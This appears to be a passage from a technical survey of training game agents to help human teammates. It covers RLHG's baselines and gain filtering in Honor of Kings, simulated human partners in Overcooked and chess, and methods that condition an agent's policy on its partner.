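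Their proof is for the natural policy gradient, which takes very large steps for rare actions, but Wukong's training uses PPO. Gao and colleagues also used Adam, which adapts its step sizes, and this may make the choice of baseline less important. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), a policy trained with fixed step sizes kept losing its high reward unless it had a baseline. With adaptive step sizes, it kept a high reward with or without a baseline in all three seeds.

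Early commitment still seems a plausible explanation for why an agent followed the human for the entire game. This explanation would be easy to test by giving HRE's value network the same 12-hour start. If most of the difference disappeared, the benefit would have come from training the value network first, and Δ_ω would be unnecessary.

### Clipping and old data

The proof also assumes that the current policy collected the data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that when another policy collected it, moving the baseline by a constant can change what the agent learns. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), lowering the baseline keeps the new policy closer to the one that generated the data. The AsymRE method lowers it to learn more from successes, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains. RLHG's higher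 baseline would instead push the policy further from its earlier behaviour.

PPO makes several updates from one batch, so its data soon comes from a slightly older policy. The ratio between new and old move probabilities corrects for this within each state, and with that correction the reference level's effects cancel out. But once the ratio reaches the clipping limit, some moves stop contributing to the update, so the effects no longer fully cancel.

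Suppose the first few updates in the worked example raise the probability of guarding the human from 0.333 to 0.4 and lower the other two actions to 0.3 each. The ratio for guarding is now 1.2, so the clip stops its samples from contributing. Without the clip, both methods would push the parameter for guarding up by 1.2. With it, only the negative advantages of the other two actions contribute. These make guarding more likely by making the other actions less likely, and the push is 0.40 with the ordinary advantages and 0.72 with RLHG. The clip therefore reduces RLHG's push less, so RLHG can change the policy more from one batch.

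This difference between the methods doesn't obviously favour RLHG. A larger shift towards behaviour that raises the human return could just as easily have produced more of the excessive following seen in HRE.

RLHG also puts more total weight on bad outcomes. The ordinary advantages in the example add up to +3.33 for the good action and −3.33 for the other two, while the RLHG advantages add up to +2 and −6. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar imbalance on language models learning to solve programming problems with PPO clipping. Extra weight on failures kept the models' choices more random and sped up early learning, but their reward later fell and they became less likely to solve a problem within 100 attempts. Extra weight on successes made the models settle too quickly on a narrow range of answers.

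If game agents behave the same way, RLHG's negative shift could help during fairly short fine-tuning but become harmful if fine-tuning runs longer. The comparison is loose because a programming answer either passes or fails, while the human return in *Honor of Kings* combines many rewards over a long match.

### When value estimates stand in for future rewards

Another possible explanation is that RLHG's estimate of the human return differed from HRE's. Wukong's training calculates returns before the match ends by combining observed rewards with a value network's predictions of the rest, using a setting called λ to balance the two. At Wukong's λ of 0.95, a reward 20 steps away directly contributes only about 36% of its usual amount, and the value predictions account for the remainder. Gao and colleagues kept Wukong's settings but didn't specify in their published algorithm which network predicts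 the rest of the human return.

If V_φ estimates the later rewards, the baseline no longer cancels out. V_φ predicts what the human will achieve if the original Wukong agents take over, so the estimate would give full credit for immediate help but much less for help that depends on the new agent's later actions. For example, if the agent escorts the human to a fight that begins 60 steps later, only about 5% of the usual reward would count directly, and V_φ would estimate the rest as though the agent might leave the human on the way. This could discourage the agent from following the human for long periods, which would fit the experiment's results. HRE's network doesn't have this bias once trained, because it predicts the human return with the current agent.

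The effect would come from undervaluing sustained help, though, and sustained help is sometimes what the human needs.

### What a filter would do

Gao and colleagues write that the agent should learn only behaviour that helps the human more than the original agent did. One way to do this is to use an indicator to ignore the human term whenever the gain is zero or negative. The text of their January 2024 preprint suggests that they did this, since it places the indicator in both the policy update and the gain network's loss. But the preprint's formula for the policy update contains no indicator. The conference version mentions the indicator only for the gain network, and so does the detailed pseudocode, which updates the policy before checking whether the gain is positive.

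The likeliest reading is that RLHG filters the gain network's training data and leaves the policy update unfiltered. The training code would settle the question, and it matters because a filtered policy update would be a different method with worse incentives. In the worked example, the human-centred advantages would become:

| | Takes the monster | Goes elsewhere | Guards the human |
|---|---|---|---|
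| Without the filter | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| With the filter | 0 | −2 | +2 |

The filter removes the penalty for taking the monster but still penalises going elsewhere, even though going elsewhere left the human slightly better off than the baseline. Unlike subtracting a baseline, filtering changes the expected gradient, because whether the filter applies depends on the action. The expected gradient for the three parameters changes from −0.89, −0.22 and +1.11 to 0, −0.67 and +0.67.

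The first update therefore lowers the parameter for going elsewhere and leaves the parameter for taking the monster unchanged. The agent eventually learns to guard the human instead of doing either, but until then it is more likely to take the monster than to leave the human alone by going elsewhere. The task advantage could make this worse, since taking the monster helps the team.

A filter could be useful if the designer only wanted to imitate the most helpful actions. It would then make more sense to drop the gain network's prediction as well and use the positive gains directly. The human-centred advantages would be 0, +1 and +5, so both helpful actions would get credit and the harmful one would get none. This would still change the expected gradient, but it would at least rank the three actions correctly.

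### Which agent deserves the credit

RLHG doesn't divide the credit among the four agents on the team. Suppose one agent can escort the human, which raises the human return from 4 to 8, while another collects gold on the far side of the map. If the first agent helps half the time, the ordinary reference level is 6, so the distant agent gets an advantage of +2 when the first agent helps and −2 when it doesn't. With a human baseline of 4, RLHG instead gives the distant agent 0 and −4. Both sets of advantages are noise for the distant agent because it had no effect on the human in either case.

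Two older ideas address this problem more directly. A *difference reward* is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had done something else, such as standing still, while its teammates acted as before. If the escort is helping, the human return is 8 whether the distant agent collects gold or stands still, so the distant agent's difference reward is 8 − 8 = 0. If the escort isn't helping, the distant agent's difference reward is 4 − 4 = 0.

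Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the fixed alternative with an average over everything the agent might have done:

$$A^i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi^i(a' \mid o^i)\,Q\left(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},a')\right)$$

*Q* is the expected return for a combination of actions, **a** is what all the agents did, and **a**⁻ⁱ is what everyone except agent *i* did. COMA's baseline averages *Q* over agent *i*'s possible actions, so it doesn't depend on the action the agent took and, like any other baseline of this kind, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It does depend on what the agent's teammates did at the same moment, which lets it remove noise that a baseline based only on the state cannot.

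Adding up difference rewards over a long game can change what the agent is trained to maximise. Within a single step, the amount subtracted for the alternative action has no effect on the gradient. Over many steps, however, the agent's earlier actions affect which states it reaches later, and so affect the amounts subtracted there.

COMA could be combined with the human reward by using *Q* to predict the human return from the joint actions of the agents and the human. The distant agent would get an advantage of zero, and the escort would get +2 for helping and −2 for not helping. But *Q* would be hard to learn. Each action in *Honor of Kings* specifies what to do, in which direction and to whom, so the network would have to predict the results of many combinations it had rarely or never seen. V_φ and Δ_ω are far easier to learn because they make only one set of predictions for each state.

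### Choosing what to compare with

Gao and colleagues compare the new agent with the one it would replace. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release an update, but it's a poor measure of whether an agent is helpful in itself. Suppose the human would get 5 alone, 4 with the original agent and 4.5 with the new one. The gain over the original is +0.5, even though the human would still be better off alone. An agent can have a positive gain just because it stops taking the human's monsters.

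Comparing the agent with no teammate at all would measure its help in a game that people can play alone, but not in *Honor of Kings*, where even a poor teammate might look better than none. Replacing the agent with one that acts at random would keep the teams the same size, but a random player in *Honor of Kings* would keep dying and strengthen the enemy, so almost any competent agent would look helpful. An ordinary human teammate might be a more useful baseline, since that is what a player would otherwise have. That comparison would require a good model of a human player in the agent's role too.

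The choice of reference matters much less for training than it does when someone reports the gain as a measure of help or uses it to filter actions. Any of these references would leave the expected policy gradient the same, provided the agent's current action didn't affect the reference. If the reference were as weak as a random player, nearly every gain would be positive, and RLHG would be almost the same as using the ordinary advantage. A strong reference would exclude most outcomes from the gain network's training and make the advantages more negative.

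Any learned baseline also becomes less reliable as the agent changes. V_φ was trained on matches with Wukong, which seldom followed its human teammate. The RLHG agent follows more, so it will sometimes reach states that were rare or absent in stage one, such as a human and an agent fighting together deep in enemy territory. V_φ must extrapolate to estimate what the human would achieve there with Wukong, and it stays frozen for the rest of training.

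The effect of an error in V_φ depends on whether the estimate is too low or too high. Suppose the true baseline in the worked example is still 4, but V_φ predicts 0. All three gains are then positive, and Δ_ω learns their average, 5.67. The reference level is also 5.67, so Δ_ω has corrected the error. If V_φ instead predicts 12, all three gains are negative, and Δ_ω has no examples to learn from in that state. Δ_ω cannot predict a negative gain, so the reference level stays at 12 or above. At 12, the advantages are −9, −7 and −3, and the updates are about fourteen times as noisy as with the ordinary average.

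The updates still point in the correct direction on average, but each one discourages the action the agent just took, even if it was the best one available. The error does more damage if V_φ also stands in for future rewards. Inflated predictions for unfamiliar states would then make the actions that lead to them seem better than they are, and the agent would learn to seek those states out.

One remedy would be to save states from stage two, let the original Wukong agents take over from there, and record how well the human model does. V_φ could then keep learning about the situations the new agent creates, but this would require extra games throughout training. An alternative that requires less computation is to remove the restriction to positive gains and let Δ_ω predict negative values, so it could correct V_φ in both directions. It would then learn the ordinary average, and the human baseline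 would affect the advantage only by giving the value network a better starting point.

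## Simulated humans as training partners

RLHG's human baseline and human gain both measure the performance of the human model, the program that takes the person's place during training. If this program doesn't play like a person, the agent learns to help a player unlike any real one. Developers can build a human model by imitating the play in recorded games, or they can train a range of invented partners and hope that it covers how real people play. Some newer methods combine the two.

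### Copying recorded play

Behaviour cloning turns each moment of a recorded game into a training example. The input is the situation, and the correct answer is what the person did next. A network gives every possible action a probability, and training raises the probability of the one the person chose. The trained model can then play any number of games.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used behavior cloning to model human Overcooked players, with data from 12 to 17 games in each of five kitchens. The model took 64 numbers as input, such as the positions of the other cook and the nearest onion relative to the player, and output a probability for each of six actions. The agent first trained with a copy of itself, which the researchers then gradually replaced with the human model.

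Sixty people played with an agent trained with a model of human players, a self-play agent or an agent from a population that had trained together. The agent trained with the model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, so they stood waiting while the human filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the model used both. In the two kitchens where this agent had no advantage, the model imitated people poorly.

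The model was trained on so few recordings that it often faced situations they didn't cover. Sometimes it repeated an action that did nothing, such as walking into the other cook, and the researchers had to make it act at random after three steps in the same place. Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse because it trains the agent to do whatever scores well with the model, even in situations where the model's behaviour is unreliable. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program designed for a partner that behaved exactly like one cloned model. The program got stuck in loops when they paired it with a second model, cloned from other games in the same kitchen.

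JueWu-SL, the human model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, is also an imitation model, but a much more capable one. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games*, trained it on recorded *Honor of Kings* matches. Its input combines numbers, such as health and gold, with simplified maps of the battlefield and the player's surroundings. It first chooses what to do, such as moving or attacking, and then the direction or target. To teach it where to go as well as how to fight, Ye and colleagues divided the map into 576 squares and trained the network to predict where the player would next make a series of attacks. The network uses this prediction when choosing an action.

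JueWu-SL could compete with players of the game's highest rank, and Gao and colleagues put it at the level of the top 1%. That made it a reasonable stand-in for the stronger half of the people in their later trial. A player from the weaker half may react late when an agent starts a fight, or die before help arrives. An agent trained only with JueWu-SL had little chance to learn what such a player needs. Newer imitation models can cover more styles of play. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) steers models of Overcooked players with short verbal descriptions, such as one that puts speed ahead of precision.

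### Playing with a weaker partner

Chess is convenient for studying weak partners because a strong engine can estimate how much each move helps or hurts. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that weakening an engine doesn't make it play like a person of a given level. The paper introduced Maia, a set of models trained on people's games.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired stronger chess programs with a version of Maia that imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. It used two formats. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak player makes it, and the two can't consult. In *hand and brain*, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses a move for a piece of that type.

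An ordinary engine chooses its move as if it will also make the team's next one. In a made-up example, a sharp move gives the team a 70% chance of winning if the engine moves next and 30% if Maia does. A quieter move gives 60% and 50%. The engine chooses the sharp move because 70% is higher than 60%. But if a coin toss decides who moves next, the quiet move is better, with an average chance of 55% against 50% for the sharp one.

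Hamade and colleagues built three agents that take the partner into account:

- The *expector* does roughly this calculation. In the tag-team format, it simulates every result of the next two coin tosses. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
- The *tree* agent searches ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations.
- The *attuned* agent is Leela, a superhuman engine, with further training on games in which Leela and Maia played as a team.

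Each agent then teamed up with Maia to play against the ordinary Leela and another Maia. The table shows the share of points each agent won with Maia, counting a draw as half a win, and the share it won alone against Leela in normal chess.

| Strong player | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
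| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents were better partners than Leela, although Leela easily beat them one-on-one. Being weaker than Leela isn't enough to make a good partner, since a second Maia did badly in the strong player's role.

But the opposing team also had a weak player, and much of the advantage came from exploiting that player. In the tag-team format, a version of the expector that could only set traps for the opponents scored 62.5%, while one that could only help its own partner scored 57%. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choices led its partner to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen alone. The team seems to have won because its opponents made bigger mistakes. This would count as good teamwork if only the result mattered, but it did not improve the partner's own play.

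The agents' success also depended on their partner. Agents designed for a stronger version of Maia beat Leela in all six tests when partnered with the weaker version, but agents designed for the weaker version lost three of six tests with the stronger one, perhaps because their traps no longer worked. This mildly supports Gao and colleagues' choice of a strong human model, though setting traps has little in common with guarding a teammate.

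When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with models of 23 individual players, the expector's median score was 53.3%, and it had a statistically clear advantage with 18 of them. But with a weakened conventional engine of about Maia's strength, the expector and the attuned agent both scored only 44%. They had learned to suit a style of play as well as a level of skill. No human players took part, so it isn't known whether a person would find these agents' moves easier to follow up.

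### Inventing a range of partners

A developer with no recordings of human play can train simulated partners instead. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues did this for Overcooked with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately, each with a copy of itself, and saved every agent at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and skill levels. They froze these partners and trained a new agent to play well with all of them.

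Training with the less skilled partners greatly improved the new agent's results. When it played with a cloned human model, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups a game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with the finished partners. With an untrained partner, the new agent's team averaged 8.6 soups and the other agent's team averaged 1.0.

In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent also outscored an agent trained with a cloned human model. But Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games in each kitchen and used half of that data to build the training partner, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well imitation could work with more data.

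Agents that train separately can still end up playing alike, so later methods reward partners for being different. Maximum Entropy Population-based training, or MEP, rewards varied actions across the population. LIPO trains each partner to score well with itself but badly with the others:

$$J(\pi_j) = J_{SP}(\pi_j) - \lambda \max_{k \neq j} J_{XP}(\pi_j, \pi_k)$$

*J_SP* is the partner's expected score with a copy of itself, *J_XP* is its expected score with another partner, and λ sets the weight of the difference between the two scores.

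*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) describes how training diverse partners can go wrong. A partner can learn a secret handshake and sabotage anyone who doesn't know it. For example, a cook might step left twice at the start, then block the serving counter for the rest of the game if the other cook doesn't do the same. This satisfies the diversity objective without producing a new way to cook, and few people would play like that.

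The CoMeDi method reduces the problem by starting some of a partner's practice from positions that arise in games with strangers. The partner has to cooperate with a copy of itself from those positions, so it can't treat an unfamiliar position as a signal to start sabotaging. This requires extra games for every new partner. Loo and colleagues reduce the need for these games by having partners practise inside a learned simulation of the game.

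### Generating partners and searching for difficult ones

However varied a population is, there are ways of playing that fall between its members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, fill these gaps with a method called GAMMA. It starts from recorded games, which can come from people, simulated agents or both. One network, the encoder, compresses a player's behaviour over a game into a short list of numbers, *z*. Another, the decoder, takes *z* and the player's game so far and predicts the next action. Training maximises

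$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

where τ is the recorded game, *q* is the encoder and *p* is the decoder. The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by β, keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so a code drawn at random from that curve should produce a plausible player. A code that lies between those of two recorded players may produce someone who plays a little like each.

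For each training game, GAMMA draws a new *z*, and the agent plays the whole game with the resulting partner. When human recordings are available, Liang and colleagues adjust the networks to fit them, average the human players' codes and draw new partners near that average. They designed this for small collections of 20 to 50 recordings.

Eighty people played with the agents in two difficult kitchens. In one, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup, an agent trained directly with an MEP population scored 64 on average, while one trained with partners that GAMMA generated from the same population scored 88. The version that also used human recordings did best in both kitchens. Among the older methods, training with a cloned human model worked best in the onion-and-tomato kitchen. It beat Fictitious Co-Play, which is further reason to doubt that human data is unnecessary.

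The generated partners can only be as varied as the recordings, because GAMMA fills the gaps between known strategies and doesn't add ones that are missing altogether. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the partners GAMMA generated from it.

Random draws also waste time on partners the agent already plays well with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, add a network called the adversary, which searches for codes that produce difficult partners. They call the method GOAT. The decoder stays frozen, so the adversary can choose among the players it generates but can't teach them to sabotage the game. The adversary's reward is the agent's *regret*:

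$$\text{Regret}(\pi_P, \pi_C) = V(\pi_P, \pi_P) - V(\pi_P, \pi_C)$$

This is the partner's expected score with a copy of itself, minus its expected score with the agent. Consider three possible partners, with invented scores:

| Partner | Score with its copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Makes onion soup | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Makes tomato soup | 100 | 40 | 60 |

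When Chaudhary and colleagues tried an adversary that simply minimised the agent's score, it mostly chose unproductive partners from whom the agent could learn little, including one that stood still in a corner. An adversary that maximises regret chooses the tomato cook instead, because that partner can do well and the agent hasn't learned how to work with it. As the agent improves, its regret with that partner shrinks and the adversary moves on to others.

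Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people in the same two kitchens. In the onion-and-tomato kitchen, it scored 38% more than the previous best method in their comparison, GAMMA with an MEP population. In the other kitchen, there was no significant difference (p = 0.349). They attribute this to the leading methods, including plain MEP, already being close to the best possible score there. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which GAMMA with human data beat the strongest older method in that kitchen by 60%.

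The GOAT study left out the version of GAMMA that used human data, so it doesn't show whether GOAT or that version is better. It may also overstate the certainty of its results. One comparison has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is far smaller than a single game from each of 40 people could plausibly produce.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn to cook in any kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent trains only with itself, but in constantly changing kitchens. The program that creates the kitchens can make up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different ones, all solvable.

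A simple game illustrates why varying the layout during training could help agents play with unfamiliar partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares. If the layout never changes, a pair trained by self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. If the squares and starting positions keep changing, no such rule works, and the agent has to pay attention to where its partner is going. Agents trained on changing layouts scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in a layout they had never seen, where perfect responses would have scored 0.955.

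In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues compared Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) with two rival methods, Fictitious Co-Play and the stronger E3T. E3T trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself and teaches it to predict its partner's actions. Agents from both rival methods trained in one kitchen at a time and scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the agents in two kitchens that CEC had not trained on but its rivals had. CEC outscored Fictitious Co-Play but not E3T. People nevertheless rated CEC as the most adaptive and least frustrating partner, and they collided with it least often. In *NiceWebRL*, Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues (2025) report that people also found CEC more human-like than E3T. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC may have lost points by adapting to people who were playing badly.

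The evidence for this preference is weaker than it looks, because the version of CEC that scored statistically significantly higher than E3T in the overall ratings had extra training in the test kitchen. The difference in collisions, however, is consistent with what people said about the agents.

It is less clear how CEC would work in *Honor of Kings*, where every match uses the same map. Different combinations of heroes might provide some of the variety, but nobody has shown that they would be enough. CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA and GOAT all train only on the team's score, so combining any of them with RLHG would mean adding a human reward. With varied partners, RLHG would also need a baseline that depends on the partner, since a strong player can achieve more than a weak one from the same position.

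### People who learn from the agent

Real people change how they play as they get to know an agent. Carroll and colleagues noticed that self-play agents in one kitchen always took the same route to deliver soup, even when someone was in the way. People worked this out and moved aside, but the cloned model couldn't. This may explain why the agent trained with the model had a smaller advantage over self-play agents when playing with people than in simulation.

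Training with a fixed partner can't prepare an agent for this kind of learning. A partner generated by GAMMA can react to earlier events in a game, but it doesn't get better at working with the agent from one game to the next. JueWu-SL also stayed fixed throughout RLHG's training. A person who discovers that the agent always follows might start fights they would otherwise avoid, or stop watching their own health. The agent never encountered such changes in training, so it could not learn to encourage the useful ones or discourage the others.

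The human baseline has the same limitation. Someone who has played many matches with Wukong may learn to reach monsters before it does, or to stay out of fights it won't join. That person would achieve more with the original agent than JueWu-SL did, so they might have learned to get some of the gain attributed to RLHG without it.

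## Conditioning the policy on the human's observed behaviour

An agent that has trained with many kinds of partner still has to work out which kind it is playing with now. If it can't, it has to settle for whatever works tolerably well with all of them. *Policy conditioning* adds an input z that describes the current human, so the policy π(a | o), which depends only on what the agent observes, becomes π(a | o, z). One network can then act differently with different people in the same situation.

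### The partner embedding in *Honor of Kings*

In RLHG, z is a *partner embedding*, a list of numbers that a network calculates from the human's recent play. At each step, the network receives observable features of the match, such as the heroes' health, positions and skills, the monsters, each team's gold and kills, and maps of bushes and health cakes. Gao and colleagues define the network's input as a sequence of these states, without the human's actions, so the network has to infer what the person did from how the states change.

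The features pass through ordinary layers into an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next and learns what to keep in it. The LSTM has 4,096 units and a sequence length of 16 steps. Its output, the partner embedding, feeds the human baseline network V_φ and the gain network Δ_ω, so both can make different predictions for different players in the same position.

The policy also takes the embedding as input. Wukong's network had taken a lot of compute to train, so Gao and colleagues enlarged it rather than train a new one. Using a technique known as surgery, they added units to one of its internal layers to take in the embedding. In simplified form, a layer that used to calculate *Wx* from its input *x* now calculates *Wx + Uz*, where *z* is the embedding. The weights *W* come from Wukong, the weights *U* start out random, and training adjusts both.

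The task gate, which switches the agent's help on or off, is a separate input and contains no information about the person. A game could let players set it themselves.

The embedding may reveal little about an individual player. In training, the human's role was always filled by JueWu-SL, a single fixed model. The heroes varied from match to match, so it was useful for the network to distinguish a healthy archer from a dying swordsman, but much less useful to distinguish a cautious player from a reckless one, because it never had to help both. It is also unclear how far back the LSTM remembers. Gao and colleagues write the history as going back to the start of the match, so it may remember more than 16 steps. If it doesn't, the embedding can show that a player is retreating but not that they retreat often.

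The experiments don't show whether the embedding helps. HRE had it too, so comparing HRE with RLHG can't isolate its effect. Wukong had neither the embedding nor the human reward, so comparing it with RLHG changes both at once. The reported ablations vary only the weight α and the threshold ξ. A simple test would be to replace one player's embedding with another's during a match. If the agent behaved the same way, the embedding would be contributing little.

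### Updating a guess about the partner

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, which gives the policy a more explicit description of its partner. It uses the same kind of encoder and decoder as GAMMA, trained entirely on recordings of simulated agents. The encoder turns 50 steps of play into a code, and the decoder uses the code to predict the next 50 actions, which encourages the codes to capture longer-term plans. A clustering algorithm then groups similar codes, and TALENTS treats each group as a strategy. In one open kitchen, the clearest grouping had 11 strategies.

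For each training game, the program picks a strategy and the decoder plays it. The agent's network gives each action a score, and TALENTS adds a learned adjustment for that strategy. If the partner always washes the plates, for example, the adjustment can make the agent less likely to wash them. The researchers also tried adding the strategy to the agent's observations, which is closer to the *Honor of Kings* design. The agent then varied its behaviour less between partners and scored lower.

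A real person arrives without a label, so TALENTS has to guess. It keeps a weight for each strategy, and at every step each strategy's decoder predicts what the person will do next. Strategies that gave the actual action a high probability gain weight:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta} \qquad\quad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{s}{K}$$

Here *p_c(a)* is the probability that strategy *c* assigned to the action, η is a learning rate, and *K* is the number of strategies. With η = 1, the left-hand rule is Bayes' rule. The right-hand rule, called fixed share, takes a fraction *s* of the total weight and divides it equally among the strategies, so no strategy's weight falls to zero.

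Suppose there are only two strategies in Overcooked. A server heads for the dishes 80% of the time and for the onions 20% of the time, and a cook does the reverse. The agent fetches onions if it thinks the human is a server and a dish if it thinks the human is a cook. The human starts as a server and then changes their mind. With η = 1 and *s* either 0 or 0.1, the agent's belief that the human is a server changes like this:

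| Human heads for | Belief without sharing | Belief with sharing | Agent's choice with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| Dishes | 0.80 | 0.77 | Onion |
| Dishes | 0.94 | 0.89 | Onion |
| Dishes | 0.98 | 0.92 | Onion |
| Onions | 0.94 | 0.72 | Onion |
| Onions | 0.80 | 0.41 | Dish |
| Onions | 0.50 | 0.18 | Dish |

With sharing, the agent changes its plan after the human's second trip to the onions instead of the fourth. The difference grows with experience. After 30 trips to the dishes, an agent without sharing would need 31 trips to the onions to change its plan, while an agent with sharing would still need only two.

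The actual TALENTS agent discounts past moves even faster. It uses a learning rate of 0.2 and a sharing rate of 0.4, so with 11 strategies no weight can exceed about 0.64, however consistent the person is. This is enough because the agent acts on whichever strategy has the highest weight. But a few unusual moves, such as a detour around the other cook, can change the agent's plan when the person hasn't changed theirs.

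Acting on the most likely strategy also ignores how many points the agent loses if it is wrong. Suppose that fetching an onion is worth 20 points if the teammate is a server and 15 if the teammate is a cook, while fetching a dish is worth 20 with a cook and nothing with a server. Fetching an onion then has the higher expected score whenever the probability of a server is above 0.2. An agent that maximised expected score would still fetch an onion when the probability in the table is 0.41 and would switch only when it reaches 0.18, whereas TALENTS switches as soon as the other strategy becomes more likely.

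The paper tested fixed share by replacing the agent's simulated partner halfway through a game. Without fixed share, the agent failed to update its guess about the partner and scored less in the second half. The paper also argues that, with an entirely new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy it knows. The mathematics doesn't quite establish this, because fixed share only limits the errors in predicting the partner's actions. A small prediction error can still lower the score substantially if it concerns an important action, such as who will serve the soup.

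### Does knowing the strategy help?

Varying the number of strategies comes closest to testing the conditioning itself. With a single strategy, the agent has nothing to distinguish, and it scored 651 on average with simulated partners in the open kitchen. With 11 strategies it scored 866, but with four it scored 620 and with 16 it scored 649, both about the same as with one. The number of strategies also affects which partners the decoder generates for training, so better training partners may explain some of the gain.

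The researchers recruited 119 people to play online and assigned each person one of three kitchens. Each person played a four-minute game with each of three agents: TALENTS, GAMMA and a best-response agent trained directly with the simulated population. The kitchens had two recipes and time limits on orders, and the researchers slowed the agents to a human pace of three or four actions a second. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents. The researchers report that people's ratings also favoured it over both, but they give detailed comparisons, for trust and for how smoothly the team worked together, only with the best-response agent.

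The informative comparison is with GAMMA, because both agents learned from partners generated from the same kind of recordings, but only TALENTS made an explicit guess about its partner. The researchers removed games with inactive players, and their statistics imply that about 86 of the 119 people remained in the analysis of scores.

Conditioning can also hurt performance when an agent trains with partners who get little done. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish an order alone, TALENTS averaged 57 points with unfamiliar simulated partners, while the best-response agent averaged 79, after both had trained with the most varied population. The researchers suggest that TALENTS trained with so many unproductive partners that it rarely saw a completed order and never became very good at the basic task.

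An agent that takes too long to identify its partner can lose the benefit of doing so. PACE, an older method, rewards its agent for actions that make the partner easier to identify. In the TALENTS experiments it averaged 313 points, compared with 343 for the best-response agent, which did not try to identify its partner, and 606 for TALENTS. The researchers attribute PACE's low score to its needing several games to recognise a partner when it had only one.

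### Learning from earlier rounds

An agent that plays several rounds with the same person can use what they did in earlier rounds from the start of each new one. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer predicts the best action from the current situation and recordings of the last five rounds, which are kept in its input, or context. Its weights don't change during play, so it adapts only through its context.

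CooT learns by imitation. Wang and colleagues began with 36 pairs of simulated players, each with a partner and a specialist that had learned to play well with that partner. The partners had hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes. For each training example, CooT sees five rounds between a partner and its specialist, then a situation drawn from elsewhere in the data, and has to predict what the specialist would do. Because the situation doesn't follow on from those rounds, CooT has to use them to work out what the partner is like and can't simply continue them.

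In the human study, 36 people played eight consecutive rounds of about 40 seconds with each of four agents in a small ring-shaped kitchen. HSP and MEP were trained by reinforcement learning with varied populations. The behaviour cloning agent learned to imitate the same specialists as CooT but received only the current situation as input.

| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | Chosen as best |
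|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 people |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 people |
| Behaviour cloning | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 people |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 people |

CooT came first on every measure, but Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for these results, and its lead over MEP in adaptivity was small. Nine people mentioned CooT adapting to them, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. Thirteen made negative comments about it, slightly more than the eleven for MEP. One participant found that CooT blocked their way at first and then improved, while another complained that it blocked their way and never moved aside. People also get better over eight rounds, so the average scores can't separate the agent's adaptation from the human's.

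The agent's own contribution is easier to see with simulated partners. In the same kitchen, CooT averaged about 30 points in the first round, when its context was empty, and about 40 over the first five. More history helped only up to a point. CooT averaged 33.9 points when it kept one round in its context, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues suggest that the oldest rounds had become misleading because CooT's own play had since changed.

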